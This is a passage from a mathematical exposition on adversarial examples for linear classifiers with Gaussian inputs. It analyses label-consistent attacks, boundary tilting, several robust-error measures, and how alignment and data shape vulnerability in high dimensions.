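and the best perturbation is parallel to $\hat w_\perp$. A consistent attacker needs $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times the budget of an unrestricted one. This factor is 1.15 at an alignment of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. In the earlier two-dimensional example the margin was 0.52 and the distance is 0.8, so the attacker needs a budget of 0.65, as in the table there.

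In other norms the orthogonal projection is usually not the nearest point. Take $w_\star=(1,1,1)$ and $\hat w=(1,0,0)$, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$. The orthogonal part is $\hat w_\perp=(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$, whose $\ell_1$ norm is $\tfrac43$. If this were the right distance, a consistent attacker could move the score by $\tfrac43\varepsilon$, although an unrestricted attacker can move it only by $\varepsilon$. The value $\tfrac43$ comes from the perturbation $\varepsilon(1,-1,-1)$, which is the best one against $\hat w_\perp$ alone but is not orthogonal to $w_\star$. The true distance is 1, and the consistent perturbation $\varepsilon(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ moves the score by the corresponding $\varepsilon$.

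In this example, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can preserve the target's score without losing any reach, even though the alignment is 0.58. An $\ell_2$ attacker loses 18% of its reach. The example also contradicts an assumption in the 2025 version of the paper that $\hat w_\perp$ never has a larger dual norm than $\hat w$. The existence condition doesn't depend on that assumption. When $w_\star$ lies along a coordinate axis, the difference disappears and the projection is a nearest point in every norm.

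### The vulnerable band

For a given classifier and budget, $\varepsilon D$ is the same for every input. An input is vulnerable if its margin is at most $\varepsilon D$, so the vulnerable inputs fill a band between two planes parallel to the model's boundary, which Vilucchio and colleagues call a tube. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the band extends a distance $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-c^2}$ on each side of the boundary.

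The attacker slides the input parallel to the target's boundary until it meets the model's boundary. At an alignment of 0.5, the two boundaries cross at 60 degrees, and the path is slightly longer than the shortest route to the model's boundary. At 0.99, they cross at 8 degrees, and the path is seven times as long as the shortest route. If the boundaries coincide, the path never reaches the model's boundary.

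The band follows the model's boundary, so an input close to the target's boundary is safe if the model's boundary is far away. Far from where the two boundaries cross, the band passes through regions where the true label is clear, and a consistent attack can flip the model's answer there as easily as anywhere else in the band. The band also contains inputs that the model already gets wrong. The same kind of perturbation makes the model's answer correct on those inputs, so the share of inputs inside the band is not an error rate.

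### How many inputs are vulnerable

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. For a fixed classifier, the score is then Gaussian with variance $\hat w^\top\Sigma\hat w$, and the probability that a consistent attack exists is the probability that the score lies within $\varepsilon D$ of zero:

$$P=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon D}{\sqrt{\hat w^\top\Sigma\,\hat w}}\right)-1,$$

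where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With covariance $I/d$ and model weights of length $\sqrt d$, the score has variance 1, and the $\ell_2$ case becomes

$$P=2\Phi\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\sqrt{1-c^2}\right)-1.$$

At $c=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the argument of $\Phi$ is 0.27 for $d=10$, 0.87 for $d=100$ and 8.7 for $d=10{,}000$. The corresponding probabilities are 0.22, 0.61 and almost 1. At $d=10{,}000$, fewer than one input in $10^{17}$ escapes the attack.

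Better alignment delays this growth but doesn't stop it. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) shows that for noiseless labels and inputs of this kind, the clean error is $\arccos(c)/\pi$, where clean error means the share of unperturbed inputs that the model gets wrong. The table combines the two formulas for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Alignment | Clean error | Vulnerable, d = 10 | Vulnerable, d = 100 | Vulnerable, d = 10,000 |
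|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 22% | 61% | practically all |
| 0.9 | 14% | 11% | 34% | practically all |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 3.6% | 11% | 84% |

A classifier with an error of 4.5% can thus have a consistent attack on 84% of its inputs. At $d=10{,}000$, half of the inputs would be safe only if the angle between the weight vectors were below 3.9 degrees, which means a clean error below about 2%. For a fixed budget, the largest angle that keeps half of the inputs safe shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

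Vilucchio and colleagues found that the probability formula agrees well with simulations. The simulations count how many random inputs satisfy the existence condition, so they test the Gaussian calculation but not the condition itself. They also place the target along a coordinate axis, where the same projection works for all norms.

The existence condition and the general probability formula hold for every norm with $q\ge1$, but the conclusion that attacks become almost certain as $d$ grows needs $q>1$. For model weights of length $\sqrt d$, standard comparisons between norms give

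$$D\ \ge\ \sqrt{1-c^2}\;d^{\,\min(1/2,\,1/q^*)}.$$

For any $q>1$ the exponent is positive, so the attacker's reach grows without limit as $d$ increases at fixed $\varepsilon$ and fixed $c<1$, whether the weights are spread out or concentrated. For $q=1$ the exponent is zero, and the outcome depends on the largest entries. With Gaussian weights, $c=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, an $\ell_1$ attacker reaches only about a quarter of inputs at $d=10{,}000$. The results that use the rescaled budget also require $q>1$.

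### Unequal variances

When the data vary more in some directions than in others, the alignment no longer determines how many inputs are vulnerable. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker's reach still depends only on the length of $\hat w_\perp$, but the spread of the scores also depends on its direction. If the data hardly vary along $\hat w_\perp$, it adds little to the scores, and the inputs stay close to the model's boundary. The attacker can still move an input in that direction, because the budget limits only the length of the perturbation.

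Vilucchio and colleagues study variances that fall off as a power law, with the $i$-th largest proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. They put the target along the direction of largest variance, fix the alignment at 0.5 and compare two classifiers. One spreads $\hat w_\perp$ over the ten directions with the next largest variances, and the other spreads it over all the remaining directions, the "tail". The tail classifier is more vulnerable at every $\beta>0$.

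Their formula gives the following values for 1,024 dimensions. The variances sum to $d$ rather than 1, so their budget of $\varepsilon=1$ corresponds to $1/\sqrt d$, about 0.03, in the scaling used above. The clean errors follow from the correlation between the two scores.

| Variances and misalignment | Clean error | Inputs with a consistent attack |
|---|---|---|
| All variances equal | 33% | 61% |
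| β = 1, ten high-variance directions | 21% | 9% |
| β = 1, remaining directions | 3.7% | 12% |

The tail classifier makes far fewer mistakes on unperturbed inputs, but more of its inputs are vulnerable to this kind of attack. Testing only on unperturbed inputs would therefore wrongly suggest that it is the more robust of the two.

Both classifiers are much less vulnerable than with equal variances, but this improvement depends on the choice of target. As $\beta$ rises, the variance concentrates along the target's direction, which moves most inputs away from the model's boundary. If the target and the misaligned part both lay in low-variance directions, the scores would shrink and the classifiers would become more vulnerable.

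### Boundary tilting

The same separation between accuracy and vulnerability is at the centre of an older account. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples exist when a boundary separates the classes well but lies close to the data because it leans along directions of low variance. For Gaussian data they calculated how many answers change when a boundary tilts from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ toward such a direction:

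$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

Here $v_z$ is the variance along the tilt direction and $v$ is the variance along the original direction. With $v=1$ and $v_z=10^{-6}$, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of answers.

Suppose the target points along the direction with variance 1 and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1. If the angle between the classifier and the target is 9 degrees, about 1.3% of inputs meet the existence condition and so have a consistent attack. At 81 degrees, 47% do, even though the clean error is only 0.2%. With equal variances, the clean error at 81 degrees would be 45%.

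Tanay and Griffin offered this account to replace the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, to which they had three objections. The first was to the argument from dimension. The change in score grows with the number of pixels, but the score grows too, so their ratio stays the same. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed perturbations of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, so the length grew nearly in proportion to image width. The perturbations looked equally strong at both sizes.

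This result is compatible with the table above, because the score grows at different rates for the two kinds of data. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged image are nearly copies of each other, so their contributions to the score add up as fast as the attacker's. The contributions of independent Gaussian coordinates mostly cancel, so the change an attacker can make to the score grows faster than the score itself. The objection rules out a general law that more pixels mean more vulnerability, but it doesn't affect the calculation for data whose typical distance from the boundary shrinks relative to the length of the input vector.

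Their second objection was that linear behaviour is not sufficient to produce adversarial examples. They built images with random pixels in the left half and a right half that was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half. Moving an image to its boundary turned the right half grey, which people would also place between the classes, and moving it further produced a real member of the other class. The existence condition also implies that no consistent attack exists, in any number of dimensions, if the learned weights are parallel to the target's.

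They also argued that the attacks on linear digit classifiers were the wrong kind of evidence. Those perturbations were visible and resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas the ones that fooled GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs, looked like faint noise.

Tanay and Griffin measured the strength of adversarial examples by an angle, as the existence condition does under the 2-norm, but they measured it from the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average. For a boundary that passes near the midpoint of the two averages, the strength equals the angle between its weight vector and the difference of the averages. This measure requires no knowledge of a target, but it doesn't include a budget, so by itself it doesn't give the share of inputs that an attacker can flip.

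For two spherical Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the difference between the averages points along the target weights, so the two references agree. Otherwise they can rank classifiers in opposite orders. If the target is the most accurate linear classifier and differs from the nearest centroid classifier, Tanay and Griffin assign the target a positive strength, although it has no consistent attacks. They call adversarial examples "type 0" if they affect the nearest centroid classifier itself, "type 1" if they affect a classifier that deviates from the centroid direction no further than the most accurate one does, and "type 2" if they affect a classifier that deviates further. The deviation can improve accuracy in type 1, but the further deviation in type 2 brings no such benefit.

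In their experiments, type 2 examples came from overfitting. They replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. With regularization, which discourages large weights, the support vector machine deviated by 3 degrees from the centroid direction. Without it, the machine fitted every noisy training image and deviated by 87 degrees, and a barely perceptible perturbation was enough to change its classification. On the 3s and 7s, the deviation rose from 4 to 83 degrees as they weakened the regularization, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularization. The most weakly regularized classifiers put much of their weight on low-variance directions but none on directions with no variance, because tilting the boundary along those cannot improve the fit to the training data.

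Regularization helped only when it acted on the original pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled every pixel to the same variance, the test error was 1.2%, but the deviation in the original pixel space was 86 degrees. Rescaling the principal components of the images in the same way gave an error of 1.5% and a deviation of practically 90 degrees. The perturbations that fooled this classifier were only about $10^{-18}$ long. Rounding errors had left tiny variances in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified them, so even random noise could change the classifier's answer.

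Tanay and Griffin suggested that a nonlinear form of tilting produces the perturbations that fool deep networks, because these look like type 2 perturbations. They did not test this on deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) further conjectured that adversarial training works by removing tilt along low-variance directions.

### Are these attacks irreducible?

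Better regularization can reduce misalignment caused by overfitting, but Vilucchio and colleagues argue that some misalignment will always remain. They distinguish the misalignment that better tuning can remove from a "statistical gap", which is the misalignment of the best possible estimator. They conclude that consistent attacks are "irreducible" under their assumptions. This conclusion depends on the amount of data, the inputs and the distribution of the target weights.

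The best possible estimator here is the Bayes-optimal one, which is computed from the examples and the distribution of the target weights, without access to the weights themselves. Aubin and colleagues give equations for its error when the target weights are Gaussian and the labels noiseless. Solving them for $\alpha=10$ examples per dimension gives an alignment of 0.991 and a clean error of 4.4%. With a budget of $1/\sqrt d$, 11% of inputs still have a consistent attack. At $\alpha=100$, the clean error is 0.44%, and 1.1% of inputs have a consistent attack.

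The gap exists at any finite $\alpha$ but shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so "irreducible" cannot mean that more data doesn't help. The amount of data needed depends on the budget. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions, even a million examples leave 11% of inputs vulnerable. If the $1/\alpha$ rate continues to hold, keeping that share constant as $d$ grows would require $\alpha$ to grow like $\sqrt d$, and the number of examples like $d^{3/2}$.

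Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression with well-chosen regularization comes extremely close to the Bayes-optimal error, while ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares, does not. For a well-tuned logistic classifier in this setting, most of the remaining misalignment is therefore the statistical gap, and little of it comes from the training method.

The distribution of the target weights matters because finitely many binary labels cannot determine continuous weights exactly. For given inputs, $n$ labels form at most $2^n$ patterns, so a learner can produce at most $2^n$ different weight vectors. In high dimension, the angle between a typical target direction and the closest of these vectors has a sine of at least about $2^{-\alpha}$. The Bayes-optimal estimator's angle is much larger than this bound, but the bound is positive and applies to every learner.

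This argument does not apply to discrete weights. If every target weight is $+1$ or $-1$, there are only $2^d$ candidates, and enough labels can rule out all but the correct one. Physicists had predicted a jump to perfect learning at about 1.249 examples per dimension. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved that the formulas behind such predictions are correct in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017). Above the threshold, the Bayes-optimal learner recovers $w_\star$ exactly, so $\hat w_\perp$ is zero and no consistent attack exists.

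For this exception, Barbier and colleagues assume that the learner knows the distribution of the weights. A method that fits continuous weights without this knowledge stays misaligned. They also find that their efficient algorithm, generalized approximate message passing, falls short of the theoretical optimum in some cases, so even when the labels determine the weights, there may be no practical way to find them.

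Vilucchio and colleagues extend the exception to sparse weights, most of which are zero, but exact recovery also requires the nonzero weights to come from a discrete set. In compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from real-valued measurements, a moderate number of measurements can determine the nonzero values exactly. Binary labels cannot do this if the nonzero weights are continuous. Even if the learner knew which weights were nonzero, the counting argument would still leave an angle whose sine is about $2^{-\alpha/s}$, where $s$ is the share of weights that are nonzero. Sparsity can make that angle much smaller, but cannot reduce it to zero.

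A misaligned classifier has a consistent attack within a small budget only if some inputs lie close enough to its boundary. With Gaussian data, some always do. If the data left a gap around the boundary, there would be no consistent attacks until $\varepsilon D$ exceeded the smallest margin.

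## The error measures and what each counts

Unlike the probability that a consistent attack exists, an error rate requires comparing predictions with the true labels before and after the attack. There are several ways to make that comparison, and they can give very different error rates for the same classifier. For example, a classifier identical to the target can have a robust error of 68% and a consistent robust error of zero.

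### Definitions

Let $y$ be the true label of an unperturbed input $x$, and let $\hat y(x)$ be the model's answer. Three of the measures ignore the target weights:

$$E_{\rm clean}=\mathbb P\big[\hat y(x)\neq y\big],$$

$$E_{\rm rob}=\mathbb P\big[\hat y(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\ \|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon\big],$$

$$E_{\rm bnd}=\mathbb P\big[\hat y(x)=y,\ \text{ and }\ \hat y(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\ \|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon\big].$$

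The clean error counts inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack. The robust error counts inputs that it misclassifies under the worst unrestricted perturbation, including those it already misclassified without an attack. The boundary error counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly until an unrestricted attack changes them.

Vilucchio and colleagues add two measures by limiting the attacker to consistent perturbations:

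$$E_{\rm rob}^{\rm cns}=\mathbb P\big[\hat y(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\ \|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon,\ \langle w_\star,\delta\rangle=0\big],$$

$$E_{\rm bnd}^{\rm cns}=\mathbb P\big[\hat y(x)=y,\ \text{ and }\ \hat y(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\ \|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon,\ \langle w_\star,\delta\rangle=0\big].$$

The consistent robust error again includes inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The consistent boundary error excludes them, so it counts only the mistakes that the attack causes.

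Papers use different names for these errors. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the clean error the "natural error". *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the clean error the "standard risk" and the boundary error the "boundary risk", which it describes as the average vulnerability of correctly labelled points.

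### How the measures relate

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error. The same split works for consistent attacks, and the proof is short. A perturbation of zero is within every budget and leaves the target's score unchanged, so it counts as permitted in all of the definitions above. An input that is wrong at first is therefore counted in both robust errors. An input that is right at first is counted only if some permitted perturbation makes it wrong, which is the condition for the matching boundary error. Every input is either right or wrong at first, so

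$$E_{\rm rob}=E_{\rm clean}+E_{\rm bnd},\qquad E_{\rm rob}^{\rm cns}=E_{\rm clean}+E_{\rm bnd}^{\rm cns}.$$

Nothing in this argument requires a linear model or Gaussian inputs.

The ordering follows just as directly. Every consistent perturbation is also available to the unrestricted attacker, and the boundary error adds a condition to the robust error. For each input, then, the indicator of a smaller measure can't be 1 where that of a larger measure is 0, and averaging over inputs gives

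$$0\le E_{\rm bnd}^{\rm cns}\le E_{\rm rob}^{\rm cns}\le E_{\rm rob}.$$

The clean error is also at most the consistent robust error, but it can be larger or smaller than the consistent boundary error. As the budget goes to zero, the consistent robust error falls to the clean error and the consistent boundary error falls to zero.

### Two scores are enough

For linear classifiers and Gaussian inputs, all five errors depend on the input through only two numbers: the target score $z=\langle w_\star,x\rangle$ and the model score $v=\langle\hat w,x\rangle$. With covariance $I/d$ and target weights of length $\sqrt d$, these scores are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and

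$$\operatorname{Var}(z)=1,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(v)=\tau,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(z,v)=m,$$

where $m=\langle w_\star,\hat w\rangle/d$ and $\tau=\|\hat w\|_2^2/d$. Their correlation is the alignment $c=m/\sqrt\tau$. Rescaling the model weights changes no answers, so let $\tau=1$ and $m=c$.

The signed margin $M=yv$ is the true label $y$ times the model score $v$. It is positive if the model is right and negative if the model is wrong. The worst attack lowers the score of an input labelled $+1$ and raises the score of an input labelled $-1$, so in both cases it subtracts the same amount from $M$, called the reach, $a$. The clean error is the probability that $M<0$. For a given attack, the robust error is the probability that $M<a$, and the boundary error is the probability that $0<M<a$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the reach is $\tilde\varepsilon$ for an unrestricted attack and $\tilde\varepsilon\sqrt{1-c^2}$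 for a consistent one, where $\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is the rescaled budget.

The distribution of $M$ is easy to find when the target is noiseless. Given a model score of $t>0$, the target score is Gaussian with mean $ct$ and variance $1-c^2$. The model is therefore right with probability $\Phi(ct/\sqrt{1-c^2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. A model score of $-t$ gives the same probability by symmetry. Adding the two cases gives the density of $M$, with $\phi$ for the standard Gaussian density:

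$$f(t)=2\,\phi(t)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,t}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right).$$

The clean error is $\arccos(c)/\pi$, and a boundary error is the integral of $f$ from 0 to $a$. With the unrestricted reach, this is the noiseless case of Tanner and colleagues' formula.

Their formula also covers label noise. If the label is the sign of the target score plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $c/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ replaces $c$ in the clean error and the density. The same replacement works for the consistent errors, but the reach keeps the original $c$ because label noise does not change the angle between the two weight vectors.

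### A worked case

For an alignment of $c=0.8$ and an $\ell_2$ budget of $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$, the unrestricted reach is 0.5 and the consistent reach is $0.5\times\sqrt{1-0.64}=0.3$. In 10,000 dimensions, a perturbation of length 0.5 is 0.5% as long as a typical input.

The clean error is $\arccos(0.8)/\pi=0.205$. Here $c/\sqrt{1-c^2}=4/3$, so the two boundary errors are

$$E_{\rm bnd}^{\rm cns}=\int_0^{0.3}2\phi(t)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac43t\right)dt=0.136,\qquad E_{\rm bnd}=\int_0^{0.5}2\phi(t)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac43t\right)dt=0.240.$$

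Adding the clean error to each gives a consistent robust error of 0.341 and a robust error of 0.444. The probability that a consistent attack exists is the probability that the model score lies within 0.3 of zero, or $2\Phi(0.3)-1=0.236$.

This probability exceeds the consistent boundary error by 0.10. The difference consists of inputs that the model gets wrong at first and that a consistent attack would correct. Sorting 1,000 inputs by signed margin shows where each kind is counted:

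| Before the attack | Size of margin | Inputs per 1,000 | Errors that count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | above 0.3 | 105 | clean, both robust errors |
| Wrong | below 0.3 | 100 | clean, both robust errors |
| Right | below 0.3 | 136 | both robust errors, both boundary errors |
| Right | 0.3 to 0.5 | 103 | robust, boundary |
| Right | above 0.5 | 556 | none |

The existence probability covers the second and third rows. It cannot be smaller than the consistent boundary error, which covers only the third row, or larger than the consistent robust error, which covers the first three.

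Label noise changes the clean error more than the consistent boundary error. With $\sigma=0.5$, the noise flips about 15% of the labels. The clean error rises from 0.205 to 0.246, while the consistent boundary error falls from 0.136 to 0.132.

A boundary error cannot exceed the share of inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, so a low boundary error can reflect poor accuracy rather than robustness. When the budget is raised to $\tilde\varepsilon=3$, a classifier whose weights are orthogonal to the target's has a consistent boundary error of 50%, since it was right on only half the inputs before the attack. The classifier with $c=0.8$ has a consistent boundary error of 72%. The orthogonal classifier has the higher consistent robust error, as expected, at 99.9% compared with 93%.

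### Converting one budget into the other

In the worked case, an unrestricted attacker with a budget of 0.3 has exactly the same reach as a consistent attacker with a budget of 0.5. Each attack subtracts 0.3 from every signed margin, so the same inputs end up wrong. In general, for a budget $\varepsilon$ in the chosen norm,

$$E_{\rm rob}^{\rm cns}(\varepsilon)=E_{\rm rob}(\rho\,\varepsilon),$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the consistent reach to the unrestricted reach. Under the 2-norm, $\rho=\sqrt{1-c^2}$, and in other norms it is the ratio of the distance $D$ from the last section to $\|\hat w\|_{q^*}$.

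Vilucchio and colleagues use this equality to bound the consistent robust error from below for Gaussian inputs and a noiseless target:

$$\rho\,E_{\rm rob}(\varepsilon)\le E_{\rm rob}^{\rm cns}(\varepsilon)\le E_{\rm rob}(\varepsilon).$$

The upper bound is the ordering from before. For the lower bound, let $F(t)$ be the probability that $M\le t$ and take $t\ge0$. If the model score lies between $-t$ and $t$, then $M\le t$ whatever the label, so $F(t)\ge2\Phi(t)-1$. And $M$ can equal $t$ only if the model score is $t$ or $-t$, so the density satisfies $f(t)\le2\phi(t)$. Together these give

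$$F(t)-t\,f(t)\ \ge\ 2\Phi(t)-1-2t\,\phi(t)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The last inequality holds because the expression is zero at $t=0$ and has derivative $2t^2\phi(t)$, which is never negative. So $F(t)/t$ never increases with $t$, and reducing the reach by a factor $\rho$ can reduce the robust error by at most the same factor. This version of the proof doesn't use the noiseless link, so the bound also holds for noisy labels.

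In the worked case, the bound is $0.6\times0.444=0.267$, and the true value is 0.341. No such bound holds for the boundary errors alone. In this case, $\rho$ times the unrestricted boundary error is $0.6\times0.240=0.144$, which is more than the consistent boundary error of 0.136. The density of $M$ at first rises with distance from the model's boundary, because the model is correct more often farther from it. Cutting the reach to 60% therefore removes more than 40% of the boundary error.

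### The perfect classifier

When the model weights point in the same direction as the target weights, $c=1$. With noiseless labels, this classifier is correct on every input, perturbed or not. Its consistent reach and both consistent errors are zero.

Its robust error is the probability that the target score lies within $\tilde\varepsilon$ of zero, which is $2\Phi(\tilde\varepsilon)-1$, or 68% at $\tilde\varepsilon=1$. In each of these cases, the perturbation changes the true label and the model changes its answer to match. The robust error counts the new answer as wrong because it uses the label of the original input.

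The robust error of any linear classifier of this kind is at least the probability that an unrestricted attack exists, because if an attack can flip the model's prediction on an input, the model is wrong either before or after the flip. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, that probability is $2\Phi(\tilde\varepsilon)-1$ for every direction of the model weights. In the worked case, even perfect alignment would only reduce the robust error from 0.444 to this minimum of 0.383.

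A classifier that always answers $+1$ is wrong on half of the inputs, and no attack changes its answer. Its robust error is therefore 50% at every budget, which is lower than the perfect classifier's when $\tilde\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness with a similar example. Their inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the true label alternates between consecutive segments of length $\varepsilon$. The Bayes classifier, which labels every segment correctly, has a clean error of 0 and a robust error of 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a clean error and a robust error of ½. Their training method, TRADES, adds a penalty for changes in the model's output within the budget. In this example, TRADES approaches the Bayes classifier when the penalty's weight is small and the constant classifier when it is large.

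The ranking reverses if only label-preserving attacks count. The Bayes classifier then has an error of 0, and the constant classifier's is still ½. This is the false conflict that Suggala and colleagues describe. TRADES may still be a good method for photographs, where small perturbations may rarely change what an image shows.

A related drawback of the unrestricted boundary error is that, for a fixed $\ell_2$ budget, it grows as the classifier improves. At $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$, it is 0.240 for $c=0.8$ and 0.383 for $c=1$. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) remark in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* that the clean error and the boundary error move in opposite directions. They say that the clean error increases with the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, but by their formulas it increases with the angle.

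The error-region definition that Diochnos and colleagues prefer also gives the perfect classifier an error of zero. In the worked case, however, it gives a higher value than the robust error because it also counts attacks that change only the true label. An input avoids the error region only if both scores have the same sign and are more than $\tilde\varepsilon$ from zero, so the error is $1-2\,\mathbb P[z>0.5,\ v>0.5]=0.563$.

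### Attacks that keep only the label

Many applications need an error measure between the consistent and unrestricted ones, in which the attacker may change the target's score but not its sign. Vilucchio and colleagues bound this measure using the other two but don't calculate it. For an $\ell_2$ budget and a noiseless target, the two scores are enough to calculate it.

Consider an input on which both scores are positive. If the attacker lowers the target score by $\beta$ and spends the rest of the budget as a consistent attacker would, the model score falls by

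$$r=c\,\beta+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\tilde\varepsilon^2-\beta^2}.$$

This is Shi and Ding's formula for strong adversarial examples, except that the input's own target score $z$ replaces their fixed second budget as the limit on $\beta$.

Without that limit, the best choice is $\beta=\tilde\varepsilon c$, which gives the full reach $r=\tilde\varepsilon$. If $|z|>\tilde\varepsilon c$, this choice already preserves the label, so the limit does not reduce the attacker's reach. If $|z|<\tilde\varepsilon c$, the attacker moves the input almost to the target's boundary, with $\beta$ just below $|z|$, and uses the rest of the budget to move parallel to the boundary. If the input is on the target's boundary, the attacker has only the consistent reach.

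Given a target score of $z>0$, the model score is Gaussian with mean $cz$ and variance $1-c^2$. The attack succeeds if the model score is below $r$. Averaging over $z$ and doubling to include negative scores gives the label-preserving robust error for $0\le c<1$:

$$E_{\rm rob}^{\rm lab}=2\int_0^{\tilde\varepsilon c}\phi(z)\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tilde\varepsilon^2-z^2}\right)dz+2\int_{\tilde\varepsilon c}^{\infty}\phi(z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tilde\varepsilon-cz}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right)dz.$$

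Like the other robust errors, it includes inputs that were wrong from the start.

In the worked case, about 69% of inputs have a target score more than $\tilde\varepsilon c=0.4$ from zero, and for these the unrestricted optimum preserves the label. The formula gives a label-preserving robust error of 0.431, compared with 0.341 for the consistent robust error and 0.444 for the unrestricted one. Of the 103 inputs per 1,000 that an unrestricted attack can make wrong but a consistent attack cannot, about 90 have a label-preserving attack, but the exact-score condition excludes them all.

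The gap widens as the classifier improves. At $\tilde\varepsilon=1$, the same formulas give:

| Alignment | Clean | Consistent robust | Label-preserving robust | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.5% | 49.7% | 66.2% | 69.4% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 36.8% | 62.5% | 68.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 12.2% | 56.5% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |

As $c$ approaches 1, the label-preserving error approaches $\Phi(\tilde\varepsilon)-\tfrac12e^{-\tilde\varepsilon^2/2}$, which is 53.8% for this budget. It drops to zero only when the alignment is exactly 1. When the two boundaries almost coincide, the model is still wrong in a thin wedge between them. An attacker who may move inputs closer to the target's boundary can push many of them into that wedge, however thin it is. A consistent attacker has to keep each input at its original distance from the target's boundary, so it can reach the wedge only by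 moving the input much further along that boundary.

The consistent robust error is a valid lower bound on the error under label-preserving attacks, but it can be very loose. At an alignment of 0.99, it is 12%, while label-preserving attacks make the model wrong on 57% of inputs. The bound is loosest for accurate classifiers, which are also the most likely to look safe by this measure.

The label-preserving error also has a weakness, which is that it falls slowly as a good classifier improves. Between alignments of 0.8 and 0.99, the clean error falls by more than three quarters, but the label-preserving error falls only from 66% to 57%. For a nearly perfect classifier, the successful attacks end very close to the target's boundary, where a slightly different target would assign the other label. How much these errors matter depends on how precisely the true boundary is defined. People may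 disagree about photographs near a boundary, so many of these errors would be hard to call mistakes. The consistent error falls toward zero as the alignment improves, so it is more useful for comparing good classifiers.

The label-preserving robust error minus the clean error is the fraction of inputs that the classifier gets right at first but gets wrong after a label-preserving attack. For a noiseless target, this is the adversarial risk that Suggala and colleagues define, with the target as the base classifier. It is 0.226 in the worked case and 0.52 at $\tilde\varepsilon=1$ and an alignment of 0.99. Their result that a Bayes classifier has no adversarial risk applies here only at perfect alignment.

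## Calculating the errors in the high-dimensional limit

The error formulas above take the alignment as given, but a learner's alignment depends on its training data. In the proportional limit, where the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow together with $\alpha=n/d$ fixed, learners trained on different examples have the same error rates even though their weights differ.

Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the errors depend on the weights only through $m=\langle w_\star,\hat w\rangle/d$ and $\tau=\|\hat w\|_2^2/d$. Both are averages over many coordinates and many examples, so they hardly vary from one dataset to the next. Their limits depend on $\alpha$, the loss and the regularization, but not on the particular examples.

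### The averaging rule

For one very simple learner, the law of large numbers is enough to find both limits. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the papers discussed here. The learner adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

Let $z_i=\langle w_\star,x_i\rangle$ be the target score of example $i$, which is a standard Gaussian. The labels are noiseless, so $y_i=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)$ and $y_iz_i=|z_i|$. Therefore

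$$m=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^n|z_i|\ \longrightarrow\ \alpha\sqrt{2/\pi},$$

because the absolute value of a standard Gaussian averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$.

The part of $x_i$ orthogonal to $w_\star$ is independent of $z_i$ and hence of the label. Multiplying it by the label flips its sign at random, which leaves its distribution unchanged. The orthogonal part of $\hat w$ is thus a sum of $n$ independent Gaussian vectors, each with a squared length of about 1. Its own squared length is about $n$, which gives

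$$\tau-m^2=\frac{\|\hat w_\perp\|_2^2}{d}\ \longrightarrow\ \alpha,\qquad c^2=\frac{m^2}{\tau}\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{2\alpha^2/\pi}{2\alpha^2/\pi+\alpha}=\frac{2\alpha}{\pi+2\alpha}.$$

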